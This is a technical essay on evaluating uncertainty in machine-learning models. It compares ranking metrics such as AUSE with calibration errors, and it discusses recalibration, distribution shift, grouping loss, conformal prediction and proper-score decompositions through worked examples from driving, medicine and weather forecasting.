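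The results do not depend on one lucky training run. Gustafsson and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained 33 networks for the depth ensembles and 16 for MC-dropout. They drew 16 sets of networks for most ensemble sizes, but only four for ensembles of 32. Any two sets of 32 from 33 networks share at least 31 members, so the variation between those four sets is almost no evidence of how much independently trained ensembles would differ.

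The classification task was semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road, pavement or car. The networks were trained on 2,975 synthetic images and tested on 500 photographs, mostly from German cities. Both the AUSE and the ECE improved as M increased, generally faster for ensembles than for MC-dropout. For ensembles, the ECE fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The reliability diagrams show that the ensembles went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident as M grew, whereas MC-dropout stayed somewhat overconfident. The AUSE and the ECE led to the same conclusion on this task, so a ranking metric is not always misleading, but the calibration results were needed to show this.

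### Depth completion methods in numbers

*Bayesian Deep Basis Fitting for Depth Completion with Uncertainty* (Qu, Liu and Taylor, 2021) follows this evaluation and reports both measures for four methods. The first saves five copies of a network at different stages of training and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The second has the network predict a variance, and the third combines the two. The fourth, which the paper proposes, recomputes the network's final layer for each image from the laser measurements and derives a variance from that calculation. Lower is better for both measures.

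| Method | Driving, 5% of pixels: AUSE / AUCE | Driving, 500 points: AUSE / AUCE | Indoor, 5% of pixels: AUSE / AUCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies | 0.445 / 0.170 | 0.459 / 0.229 | 0.036 / 0.202 |
| Predicted variance | 0.149 / 0.125 | 0.299 / 0.095 | 0.018 / 0.210 |
| Both combined | 0.142 / 0.117 | 0.273 / 0.036 | 0.018 / 0.256 |
| Recomputed final layer | 0.110 / 0.136 | 0.392 / 0.014 | 0.007 / 0.039 |

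On driving scenes with measurements for 5% of the pixels, the recomputed layer has the best AUSE and the combined method has the best AUCE. With 500 points, the combined method has the best AUSE and the recomputed layer has the best AUCE. On indoor scenes, the recomputed layer is best on both measures, but among the other three methods, the one with the worst AUSE has the best AUCE.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from a difference in accuracy. Qu and colleagues don't mention dividing the AUSE by the mean error. With 5% of the pixels, the mean error was 0.70 metres for the recomputed layer and 1.27 metres for the combined method. If their AUSE is in metres, dividing it by these errors gives 0.16 for the recomputed layer and 0.11 for the combined method, so the combined method does better on both measures. With 500 points, the disagreement remains after the same division.

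They also compared their method with an earlier one for which only the AUSE was available. The AUSE scores were almost equal, 0.057 and 0.055, but their own method had an AUCE of 0.23 on that test. Under the Laplace distribution they assume, a constant error in σ by a factor of about 2.7 would give the same AUCE. Two methods with the same AUSE could therefore differ greatly in how far a user can trust their intervals.

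### A wrong model with an almost perfect AUSE

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues examined the metrics on data whose true distribution they knew. They generated four datasets with a single input x, each with 100,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases:

- **Constant noise:** a cosine curve plus normal noise with σ = 0.1.
- **Varying noise:** the same curve, with σ = 0.4 |cos(1.5πx)|.
- **Two branches:** y is 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx) with equal chance, plus noise with σ = 0.05.
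- **A gap:** y is 0.5 + cos(4πx) plus noise with σ = 0.05, but the training data contain no cases with x between 0.35 and 0.65, a range that holds 30% of the test inputs.

On each dataset they trained an ensemble of five networks, which predicts a normal distribution, and an energy-based model, which scores every possible y for a given x and can therefore represent distributions of any shape. They also computed AUSE and calibration error for the true distribution, and both models came close to its values on the first two datasets. The table shows the results for the other two. The calibration error is the quantile score of Kuleshov and colleagues.

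| Dataset | Model | AUSE | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches | True distribution | 0.518 | below 0.001 | −0.79 |
| Two branches | Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 |
| Two branches | Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
| Gap | True distribution | 0.545 | 0.0001 | −1.59 |
| Gap | Energy-based model | 1.389 | 0.0298 | 31.2 |
| Gap | Ensemble | 0.602 | 0.0145 | 36.4 |

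On the two-branch data, the ensemble has a nearly perfect AUSE even though its predictions are badly wrong. A normal distribution has only one peak, so the ensemble predicts the midpoint, 0.5, where hardly any outcomes lie. Its error is almost exactly |cos(2πx)|, the distance from the midpoint to either branch. This distance depends only on x, so the networks can learn it, and their σ sorts the errors almost perfectly. A model that represents both branches makes errors that depend on a coin toss or on small random noise, which no σ can predict.

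Since each model has its own oracle and its own mean error, the AUSE measures how predictable a model's errors are, and large errors can be very predictable. The ensemble's lower AUSE (0.007, against 0.518 for the true distribution) therefore doesn't mean that its uncertainties are better.

The calibration error reveals the problem because every outcome lies about one σ from the ensemble's prediction, so intervals below the 68% level contain almost no outcomes and intervals above it contain almost all of them. If the noise were zero, the AUCE would be 0.28. The choice of calibration measure still matters. The typical error equals σ at every x, so the ENCE would be close to zero, and an evaluator who paired it with the AUSE would have found two excellent scores for a model that puts its highest probability density where almost no outcomes fall.

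On the data with a gap, the true distribution has the same σ everywhere, so its AUSE of 0.55 is about what any removal order would give. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues take the ensemble's AUSE of 0.60 as a sign that it finds unfamiliar inputs almost as well as the true distribution, but the true distribution has no unfamiliar inputs to find. The energy-based model's AUSE of 1.39 is worse than that of random removal, which is never above 1 in expectation. The ensemble's NLL shows how overconfident it was. If nearly all of the NLL comes from the gap, the ensemble's errors there are typically about 16 times its predicted σ.

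They also tested a stereo network, which estimates how far each point shifts between the images of two cameras, and added increasing noise to the images. The mean error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while the AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099. They took this as evidence that the network can quantify its uncertainty under noise. But multiplying each AUSE by the mean error gives 0.16 and 0.54 pixels, so the absolute loss from imperfect ranking more than tripled. The calibration error also improved, from 0.27 to 0.17, so neither it nor the AUSE can replace the mean error.

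They also varied the number of test cases from 8 to 65,536. The calibration error needed the fewest cases to stabilize, followed by the AUSE, the NLL and the Spearman correlation, and all four were stable above about 1,000 cases. They ran this test only on the dataset with varying noise.

### The Spearman correlations near zero

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues report Spearman correlations close to zero in all their experiments, even for the true distribution. This is correct for the constant-noise data, since a constant σ can't rank anything, but it can't be right for the varying-noise data.

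For the true distribution, the absolute error is σ times |Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of σ. Taking logarithms gives

log |error| = log σ + log |Z|.

The variance of log |Z| is π²/8. Because σ is proportional to |cos(1.5πx)| and x is spread evenly over whole periods of that function, the variance of log σ is π²/12. The correlation between log σ and log |error| is therefore

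√[(π²/12) / (π²/12 + π²/8)] = √(2/5) ≈ 0.63.

Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of logarithms. For this dataset, numerical integration gives a correlation of about 0.54, but the paper reports 0.028. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 1,000 cases it changes the correlation by only a few hundredths.

Their explanation is that points near x = 0 have similar stated uncertainties but very different errors. This is true, and it explains why the correlation is 0.54 instead of 1, but it can't reduce the correlation to zero. Their AUSE of 0.23 for the true distribution also contradicts a zero correlation, because removing points at random would give about 0.67 on the same errors.

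A mistake in the calculation is the most likely cause. For example, a common sorting function returns the positions of the sorted items instead of their ranks, and correlating two such lists gives a value near zero almost regardless of the data. These experiments therefore give little support to their advice to replace Spearman correlation with the AUSE, but their argument for reporting a calibration error doesn't depend on the Spearman results.

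### Decisions that need the size of the uncertainty

A safety margin set as a multiple of σ is only correct if σ is the right size. Suppose a car should accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 that an obstacle is closer than it assumes. If errors are normal, it has to subtract 3.09σ from the estimated distance. If the model's σ is half the true value, the margin covers only 1.55 true standard deviations, and the risk is about 6 in 100. Halving every σ doesn't change the AUSE, because the ranking stays the same.

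Combining sensors also depends on the size of σ. Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, call calibrated uncertainties an essential requirement for sensor fusion, and Qu and colleagues describe Bayesian sensor fusion as the dominant approach in robotics. When two sensors have independent errors, the best estimate weights each measurement by 1/σ². For example, if a camera with a σ of 2 metres estimates 20 metres and a laser with a σ of 1 metre measures 22, the normalised weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate is 21.6 metres with a σ of 0.89.

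If the camera's network outputs a σ of 1 metre, both weights become 0.5 and the estimate is 21 metres. The true σ of this estimate is 1.12 metres, which is worse than the laser alone, but the car calculates it as 0.71 metres. If the σ given for each sensor is half its true value, the weights are correct again, but the calculated σ of the combined estimate is still half its true value.

Choosing an action by its expected loss requires a correct probability. If needless braking has a loss of 1 and hitting an obstacle has a loss of 100, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 1%. A detector that outputs 0.5% when the true frequency is 3% keeps the car moving, for an average loss of 3 instead of about 1. Engineers could instead choose the threshold by testing several on labelled data, which would depend only on the order of the probabilities. But this recalibrates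 the detector at a single point, and they would have to repeat it whenever the losses changed.

### Decisions that need only the order

Choosing a fixed number of cases for review requires only ranking them by confidence. If a clinic's doctors can recheck 100 of 1,000 scans, they should recheck the 100 with the lowest confidence, whether those confidences are 0.6 or 0.99. The same is true of discarding the least confident 20% of pixels in an optical flow field. For these uses, a ranking metric should be the main result, and a large calibration error does no harm.

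The size of the confidences matters, as well as their order, if the clinic changes the rule slightly. If the clinic rechecks every scan with a confidence below 90%, it will recheck too few when the network is overconfident. If it puts scans from two networks into one queue, their confidences must be on the same scale, or most of the rechecks will go to scans from the less confident network. If it wants to know how many mistakes remain among the 900 scans that nobody rechecked, it needs calibrated confidences or a labelled sample.

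### Can't recalibration fix the size afterwards?

Recalibration can correct the size of σ with little labelled data, so the calibration error may still seem unimportant. The usual method for regression is variance scaling, which multiplies every variance by the same number. With normal errors and 200 independent labelled cases, the resulting factor for σ is accurate to about 5%. Improving the ranking is harder because the model has to learn which inputs are difficult, which usually requires retraining or a different model.

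For researchers who compare methods, this is a good reason to recalibrate all the methods in the same way first and then give more weight to the ranking. But recalibration needs labelled data that the model hasn't trained on. Qu and colleagues avoided this requirement for their own method by using the last pass through the training data. They divided each squared error by the predicted variance, averaged the results, and multiplied every predicted variance by this average. This worked only because their network was about as overconfident on its training data as on new data. That wasn't true of the other methods, so correcting them would have required extra data, and Qu and colleagues left them uncorrected. The AUCE comparison in the table therefore favours their method.

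Their formula also contains a mistake. They divide each squared error by b², where b is the width parameter of the Laplace distribution, and expect an average of 1 for a correct model. The average is actually 2, because the variance of a Laplace distribution is 2b². As printed, the correction would double the variance of a calibrated model, which would raise its AUCE from 0 to 0.09 but leave its AUSE unchanged. So even a correction that uses a single number needs to be checked with a calibration error.

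Multiplying σ by a constant also can't repair every kind of miscalibration. For the ensemble on the two-branch data, all the outcomes lie about the same number of σ from the prediction. Rescaling σ changes that number for all of them together, so the intervals at every level still contain either almost none or almost all of the outcomes.

### When conditions change

Recalibration corrects the model for the conditions under which the labels were collected. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested what happens when those conditions change. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme.

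"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) fitted the temperature T on ordinary validation images, then distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under weak distortions, but the ECE rose considerably under strong ones. The scaled network was still better calibrated than the unscaled one, but ensembles of ten networks without recalibration were better calibrated than both, and more accurate. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five networks.

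Ovadia and colleagues tested the same method on click prediction for 37 million online advertisements. To imitate changes in the data, they replaced a share of the category labels with random ones, and the recalibrated network then had a worse Brier score than the original. These networks date from 2019, so the results don't show how large the effect is today, but the mechanism is general. The recalibrated ensembles of Tolloso and colleagues got worse in the same way at higher energies.

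The direction of the change is hard to predict. Qu and colleagues trained the combined method with 500 laser points per image and tested it with 50. Its AUCE rose from 0.036 to 0.188 on driving scenes but fell from 0.205 to 0.052 on indoor scenes. Rankings can also get worse. When they trained the saved-copies method on synthetic roads instead of real ones and tested it on real roads, its AUSE rose from 0.27 to 0.88 while its AUCE stayed at 0.161. Recalibrating a model on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that either measure will hold on another, so both have to be computed again.

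### When recalibration changes the order

The objection also assumes that recalibration does not change the ranking. That is true of variance scaling, which multiplies every σ by the same factor, but the order can change if the factor depends on something other than σ. If an engineer fits separate factors for day and night photographs, for example, a night photograph can become more uncertain than a day photograph that used to rank above it. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it often gives the same value to cases that had different ones, so the ranking no longer separates them.

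The method of Kuleshov and colleagues uses one curve to remap the predicted cumulative probabilities for all cases. With normal predictions, the new interval widths stay proportional to σ, so ranking cases by width gives the same order as before. But the median can shift by an amount proportional to σ. If the user takes the new median as the prediction, the errors change, and so do the oracle and the AUSE.

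Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps the largest score largest. But it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With T = 2, the new probabilities are the square roots of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1.

| Input | Probabilities before | Confidence before | Confidence after T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
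| A | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

A doctor who checks the least confident case first would start with A before scaling and with B afterwards. The order changes because B's remaining probability is spread over two classes, and the square root increases small probabilities by a larger factor. This can't happen with only two classes, because each case's confidence then depends on a single difference between scores, and dividing all the differences by T keeps their order. With more classes, the AUSE, the AURC and the AUROC for detecting errors can all change with the temperature, so evaluators have to recompute them after recalibration.

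### Which temperature is best?

Wolf and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on which calibration measure is used, which raises a further doubt about reporting these measures. They trained a segmentation network on a driving dataset from Audi and tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10 on 200 images. The table shows the best temperature for each measure, averaged over the classes.

| Measure | Best temperature |
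|---|---|
| ECE | 0.4 |
| UCE for classifiers (error rate against entropy) | 0.4 |
| Brier score | 0.4 |
| NLL | 0.6 |
| AUSE, sorted by entropy | 0.9 |
| AUSE, sorted by 1 − confidence | 1.8 |

Entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over all the classes. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the freedom to choose the measure hinders official approval of safety-critical driving functions.

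The two temperatures can give very different probabilities. If only two classes are plausible for a pixel and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.90, scaling changes it to 0.996 at T = 0.4 and to 0.77 at T = 1.8. The AUSE doesn't measure calibration, so its best temperature need not match that of the ECE. The ECE, the Brier score and the NLL are all best at temperatures below 1, so the network was underconfident. Choosing T = 1.8 to optimize the AUSE would have made it more underconfident. This result is therefore better evidence for reporting both kinds of measure than against calibration errors. An engineer can use one temperature for the probabilities in the car's calculations and another for the scores that sort the pixels.

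The gap between temperatures of 0.4 and 0.6 is a disagreement about calibration. A stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.975 at T = 0.6, so the stated chance of a mistake is 2.5%, compared with 0.4% at T = 0.4. The ECE examines only the predicted class and depends mainly on the top bin, because most pixels have very high confidence. Wolf and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for driving, because the rare low-confidence situations are the most critical. The area between the reliability curve and the diagonal, which weights every part of the confidence range equally, reached its best value at yet another temperature.

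Their version of the UCE can be far from zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because it compares the error rate with the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They mention that a classifier with three classes and a confidence of 95% has a scaled entropy between 18% and 21%. If it is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is 5%.

The best temperature also differed between classes, from 0.2 for small vehicles to 0.9 for animals by ECE, and it varied most for the rare classes. The test used one network and 200 images, with no confidence intervals, so some of the differences between the measures may be due to chance. Even so, the measures all indicate that the probabilities need sharpening, though by different amounts, which no ranking metric could have revealed.

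## What does a low calibration error leave out?

A model can have a low calibration error even if it states the same probability for every case, or if its mistakes cancel when the evaluator averages them. A ranking metric can't detect other problems, such as every predicted standard deviation being ten times too small.

### Always stating the base rate

DeGroot and Fienberg described a calibrated but useless forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain (the base rate) as the chance of rain every day. All days fall into one group, so the calibration error is exactly zero, but the AUROC for telling wet days from dry ones is 0.5, the chance level.

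Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy reduces any classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, apart from random variation, without changing the predicted classes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls a modification with these effects "absurd" and uses it to argue that the ECE has severe limits as a metric.

Real models show a milder form of this. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that simplify a large ensemble of decision trees into a model that people can read. One method, DFT, had the lowest ECE of the simplified models, but its Brier score and log loss were much worse than those of the others. Its ECE was low because its low average confidence (0.723) was close to its low accuracy (0.717). The paper's proposed method was more accurate (0.861) but overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.910. The differences in ECE were not statistically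 significant, which is one more reason not to choose a method by ECE alone.

A regression model can have zero ENCE by stating the same σ for every case, equal to its overall root-mean-square error. Levi and colleagues noticed this and proposed also reporting the coefficient of variation of σ, which is the standard deviation of the stated σ values divided by their mean, and is zero when σ is constant. But this coefficient doesn't use the outcomes, so a model can also raise it by stating σ values at random.

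### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose the distance model's errors have a true σ of 1 metre for every photograph. The model states 0.5 metres for half the photographs, chosen at random, and 2 metres for the rest. Every stated σ is wrong by a factor of two, but the pooled coverage is much closer to the nominal level than the coverage in either half.

| Nominal level | Coverage where σ = 0.5 | Coverage where σ = 2 | Pooled coverage |
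|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 82% | 54% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 95% | 67% | 99.99% | 84% |

The model's pooled coverage is too high below the 65% level and too low above it. The average absolute gap over all levels, the AUCE, is 0.048. Another model that stated every σ 14% too small would have the same AUCE, so a reader who saw only this value would think the first model was slightly miscalibrated.

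| Measure | Correct model (σ = 1) | Random model (σ = 0.5 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| AUCE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean QCE | 0 | 0.205 |
| ENCE | 0 | 0.75 |
| AUSE | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Coefficient of variation of σ | 0 | 0.6 |
| CRPS | 0.56 m | 0.63 m |

The ENCE and the QCE reveal the mistake because they check the two σ values separately. The ENCE is 1 in the group with σ = 0.5 and 0.5 in the group with σ = 2, which averages 0.75. The random model ties with the correct one on the AUSE, because all errors come from the same distribution and no order of removing them is better than another. An evaluator who reported only the AUCE and the AUSE would therefore see little wrong. The random model even scores better than the correct one on the coefficient of variation.

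Errors in the predicted widths can cancel completely. Levi and colleagues give an example in which outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the model predicts Cauchy distributions centred on zero. The model sets each width at random, as the absolute value of another standard normal variable. An outcome divided by its width is then a ratio of two independent normal variables, which follows a Cauchy distribution, so every predicted quantile has exactly the right share of outcomes below it. The AUCE is zero although the widths carry no information. Levi and colleagues also show that the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues can bring the AUCE to zero for practically any set of σ values, because it fits a single curve to the shares pooled over all predictions.

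Errors in the shape of individual forecasts can also cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster who knows the true distribution of each outcome but reports an equal mixture of it and a copy shifted up or down by one unit at random. Every forecast is wrong, yet the forecaster's quantiles are calibrated at every level.

### Calibration within subgroups

Checking calibration separately at each level of σ or confidence prevents errors at different levels from cancelling, but errors can still cancel among cases at the same level. The classifier that gave 90% confidence to 80 sharp and 20 blurred photographs had a calibration error of zero overall, but 0.10 on the sharp photographs and 0.40 on the blurred ones.

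Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap. One summary is MaxECE, the largest ECE of any subgroup, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports. The MaxECE for the photographs is 0.40. The paper divides each subgroup's error by the subgroup's size, because otherwise a large error in a small subgroup might barely affect the result. Without the division, the sharp and the blurred photographs would each have an error of 0.08.

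MaxECE, the largest ECE among a set of subgroups, is noisy when the subgroups are small. With five bins, a perfectly calibrated subgroup of 100 cases with an accuracy of 0.9 has an expected ECE of about 0.05, and the largest of twenty such values will be well above that. Reports should therefore compare MaxECE with what calibrated subgroups of the same sizes would give.

In *MCGrad*, a paper from Meta, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write that companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. They give three possible reasons: engineers have to specify the subgroups by hand and often struggle to do so, the methods don't scale to large systems, and they can worsen other measures such as log loss.

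### Grouping loss

A calibrated classifier can still give wrong probabilities within subgroups that nobody has identified. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people. Sixty percent of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one half in which everyone has it and another in which 20% do. The 60% would then be wrong for every person in the group.

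Write Q for the true probability given everything the model can observe about a case, and C, as before, for the frequency among all cases with the same output. The grouping loss measures how far Q is spread around C. Under the Brier score it is

E[(C − Q)²],

the average variance of the true probabilities among cases that received the same statement. In the cancer example, Q is 0.4 away from C for everyone, so the grouping loss is 0.16 and the calibration error is zero. Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because it gives cases with the same output the same new output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that even well-regarded works confuse the two quantities and treat a calibrated probability as the true probability for an individual.

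The true probabilities are unknown, so the grouping loss is harder to estimate than the calibration error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound:

1. Group the test cases by confidence, for example into 15 bins.
2. On half of the data, train a decision tree in each bin that splits the cases into regions with different outcome frequencies.
3. On the other half, compute the frequency in each region and its variance around the frequency of the whole bin.
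4. Subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, and the variance that comes from pooling different confidences in one bin.

If a bin at 0.7 splits into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, it contributes a variance of 0.01. Differences within a region go undetected, so the result is only a lower bound. Binning understates the calibration error and, without the correction in step 4, overstates the grouping loss.

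They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic recalibration, a small ConvNeXt was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. A Vision Transformer with slightly higher accuracy had less grouping loss. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or none, and a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss only on topics absent from its training. A lower bound near zero doesn't rule out grouping loss, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar data increase it.

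Because of grouping loss, combining calibrated models can also produce an uncalibrated one. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and two calibrated tests with independent errors each give a risk of either 80% or 20%. When both give 80%, the true risk is 94%, but their average is still 80%. The average is underconfident because it doesn't account for how the second test separates patients to whom the first gave the same risk. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that averaging calibrated classifiers does not, in general, give a calibrated one.

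### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a popular way to get intervals with the right coverage from any model, without assuming normal errors. In its simplest form, the user sets aside 999 labelled cases, computes the absolute error of each prediction, and takes the 900th smallest. Adding and subtracting this number gives an interval around each new prediction. The interval contains the true value with at least 90% probability, provided that the new case and the 999 others were equally likely to come in any order. If road conditions change after the 999 cases were collected, the guarantee no longer applies.

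The conformal guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If the distance model has a σ of 1 metre on clear photographs and 4 metres on foggy ones, and each kind makes up half of the total, the conformal interval is plus or minus 5.1 metres for every photograph. It covers practically all of the distances in clear photographs and 80% of those in foggy ones, which averages 90%. Correct 90% intervals would be plus or minus 1.6 metres for clear photographs and 6.6 metres for foggy ones. An evaluator who checks only the pooled coverage at the 90% level finds nothing wrong, although in fog the true distance falls outside the interval twice as often as intended.

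Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input and still give useful prediction sets. If a feature such as brightness varies continuously, the labelled cases almost never include one with exactly the same value as the new case, so a method that assumes nothing can't rule out extreme outcomes at that value. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the resulting theorem, that such a method must give infinitely large prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar impossibility result from a new analysis of how small conformal sets can be. A method can still guarantee coverage for each of a few large groups, for instance by calibrating clear and foggy photographs separately.

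Users can measure how much the coverage varies. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict from the features whether an interval will contain the true value. If the classifier predicts this better on held-out cases than the constant 0.9 does, the coverage depends on the input. The improvement, measured with a suitable proper score, is in expectation a lower bound on the average distance between the coverage at each input and 90%.

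In a test on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes, standard conformal intervals had the right coverage overall, but their coverage at a given input differed from the 90% target by 9.8 percentage points on average. With 1,500 test cases, the new method estimated this gap at 9.1 points for the standard intervals and close to zero for ideal ones. A common older check, which clusters the inputs and compares coverage across the clusters, gave 1.6 points for the standard intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, so it couldn't distinguish them.

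Conformal intervals adapt to the input only if the model's uncertainty estimates already partly reflect which inputs are difficult. If the user divides each error by the model's σ before sorting, then multiplies the resulting cutoff by σ, correct σ values give 90% coverage in both clear and foggy photographs. With uninformative σ values, average coverage is still 90%, but the individual intervals are poor. In a benchmark on 12 real datasets, Braun and colleagues found that methods designed for even coverage had the most even coverage but often produced larger prediction sets.

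### Splitting a proper score into its parts

A proper score responds to miscalibration and to a lack of information, and it splits into a part for each. Let f be the stated probability of an event, C the frequency of the event among cases with that statement, and b the base rate. Among cases with the same f, the expected Brier score is

(f − C)² + C(1 − C).

Averaged over all cases, C(1 − C) equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of C. The whole score is therefore

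Brier score = E[(f − C)²] − E[(C − b)²] + b(1 − b).

Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how much outcome frequencies differ between cases that received different predictions, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it.

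For example, suppose a place has a west wind on half of all days and an east wind on the other half. Rain follows 85% of the west-wind days and 15% of the east-wind days, so it rains on half of all days.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the wind | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.1225 | 0.147 | 0.699 |
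| 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the wind | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.128 | 0.423 |

The forecaster who always says 0.5 has a lower calibration error than the overconfident forecaster but a far worse Brier score. Miscalibration adds 0.020 to the overconfident forecaster's Brier score, but distinguishing the winds lowers it by 0.1225. Recalibration would turn the second row into the third but would leave the first unchanged.

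The first forecaster's lack of resolution appears as grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write the score as the sum of miscalibration, grouping loss and a remainder that no model with the same features can avoid. If wind is the only available feature, the remainder is 0.1275 for all three forecasters. The first has a grouping loss of 0.1225, and the other two have none. Under the Brier score, resolution and grouping loss add to the same total for every model with the same features.

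Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-part split to every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes. Write e(q) for the expected score of a forecaster who states the true distribution q, and d(p, q) for the extra loss from stating p instead. Then

expected score = e(b) − E[d(b, C)] + E[d(f, C)],

with the terms in the order uncertainty, resolution, reliability. For the Brier score, d is the squared difference, and for the log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the second row of the table, the log loss of 0.699 consists of 0.693 − 0.270 + 0.277.

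Gruber and Buettner proved the split for arbitrary predictive distributions under mild conditions, so it also applies to regression. For the model with random σ values of 0.5 and 2, the reliability term of the NLL is 0.56, whereas the AUCE is only 0.05. Pohle (2020) argues that calibration and resolution together characterize accurate forecasts of every type, from a single number to a full distribution.

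### Is one proper score enough?

A proper score covers both calibration and resolution, so reporting a calibration error and a ranking metric separately may seem unnecessary. A forecaster can't improve the expected value of a proper score by misreporting, but can bring the calibration error to zero by always predicting the base rate. Bröcker also proved that a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as a less-informed one. For these reasons, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook on uncertainty in neural networks, recommends proper scores over other scores.

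But the total doesn't show whether the error comes from poor calibration or from uninformative forecasts. Another forecaster uses an instrument less informative than the wind, states 0.82 and 0.18 equally often, and is calibrated. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.148, almost the same as the overconfident forecaster's 0.147. Recalibration would lower the overconfident forecaster's score to 0.128, but the calibrated forecaster can improve only with a better instrument.

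What counts as a good Brier score also depends on the data. For a disease that affects 1% of people, predicting a 1% risk for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks far better than 0.128 even though the prediction doesn't distinguish between patients. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a score of 0.15 may have the best possible probabilities or poor ones, depending on how predictable the outcomes are. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) adds that a good model can get a bad score by chance on a small test set. In the benchmark by Wibbeke and colleagues, proper scores similarly depended on how difficult the data were.

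Dividing the Brier score by that of the base-rate forecast removes part of the problem. The resulting skill score is 1 − 0.147/0.25 = 0.41 for the overconfident forecaster and 0 for the one who always forecasts 0.5. It equals (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty, so it still combines resolution and reliability in one number.

Proper scores can also rank forecasters differently. The overconfident forecaster has a much better Brier score than the constant one, but a slightly worse log loss (0.699 against 0.693). A proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities rank first, so two proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues against comparing calibration by proper scores because of such disagreements and because high accuracy alone can produce a low loss.

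The log loss has no upper limit. If it rains after a forecast of 0.01, the log loss for that day is 4.6, and after a forecast of 0 it is infinite. The overconfident forecaster is wrong on 15% of days, and those days account for 99% of the log loss. A single mislabelled case can therefore dominate the average. The Brier score of one case never exceeds 1, but this makes it insensitive to rare events. If a disease affects 1 person in 100 and a model gives everyone a risk of 1 in 10,000, its Brier score is only 1% worse than if it gave everyone the correct risk, while its log loss is 65% worse. Which score to use depends on whether such a mistake matters to the user.

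### How the parts relate to AUCE and AUSE

The reliability term and the AUCE both measure calibration, but the AUCE is the weaker test. If the reliability term of a strictly proper score is zero, the model is distribution calibrated, so its pooled coverage is right at every level. But pooled coverage can be right at every level without distribution calibration, as the random σ values show.

Resolution is related to the AUSE more loosely. Multiplying every σ by the same factor changes neither, but resolution does not depend on whether the forecasts are in the right order. If the overconfident forecaster swapped the two forecasts, stating 0.01 on west-wind days and 0.99 on east-wind days, the resolution would still be 0.1225, since the two groups would still have different frequencies of rain. The reliability term would rise from 0.020 to 0.71. The same mistake would worsen a ranking metric.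 In the decomposition, a reversed order is therefore a calibration error, and recalibration can repair it if the recalibration is allowed to reverse the order.

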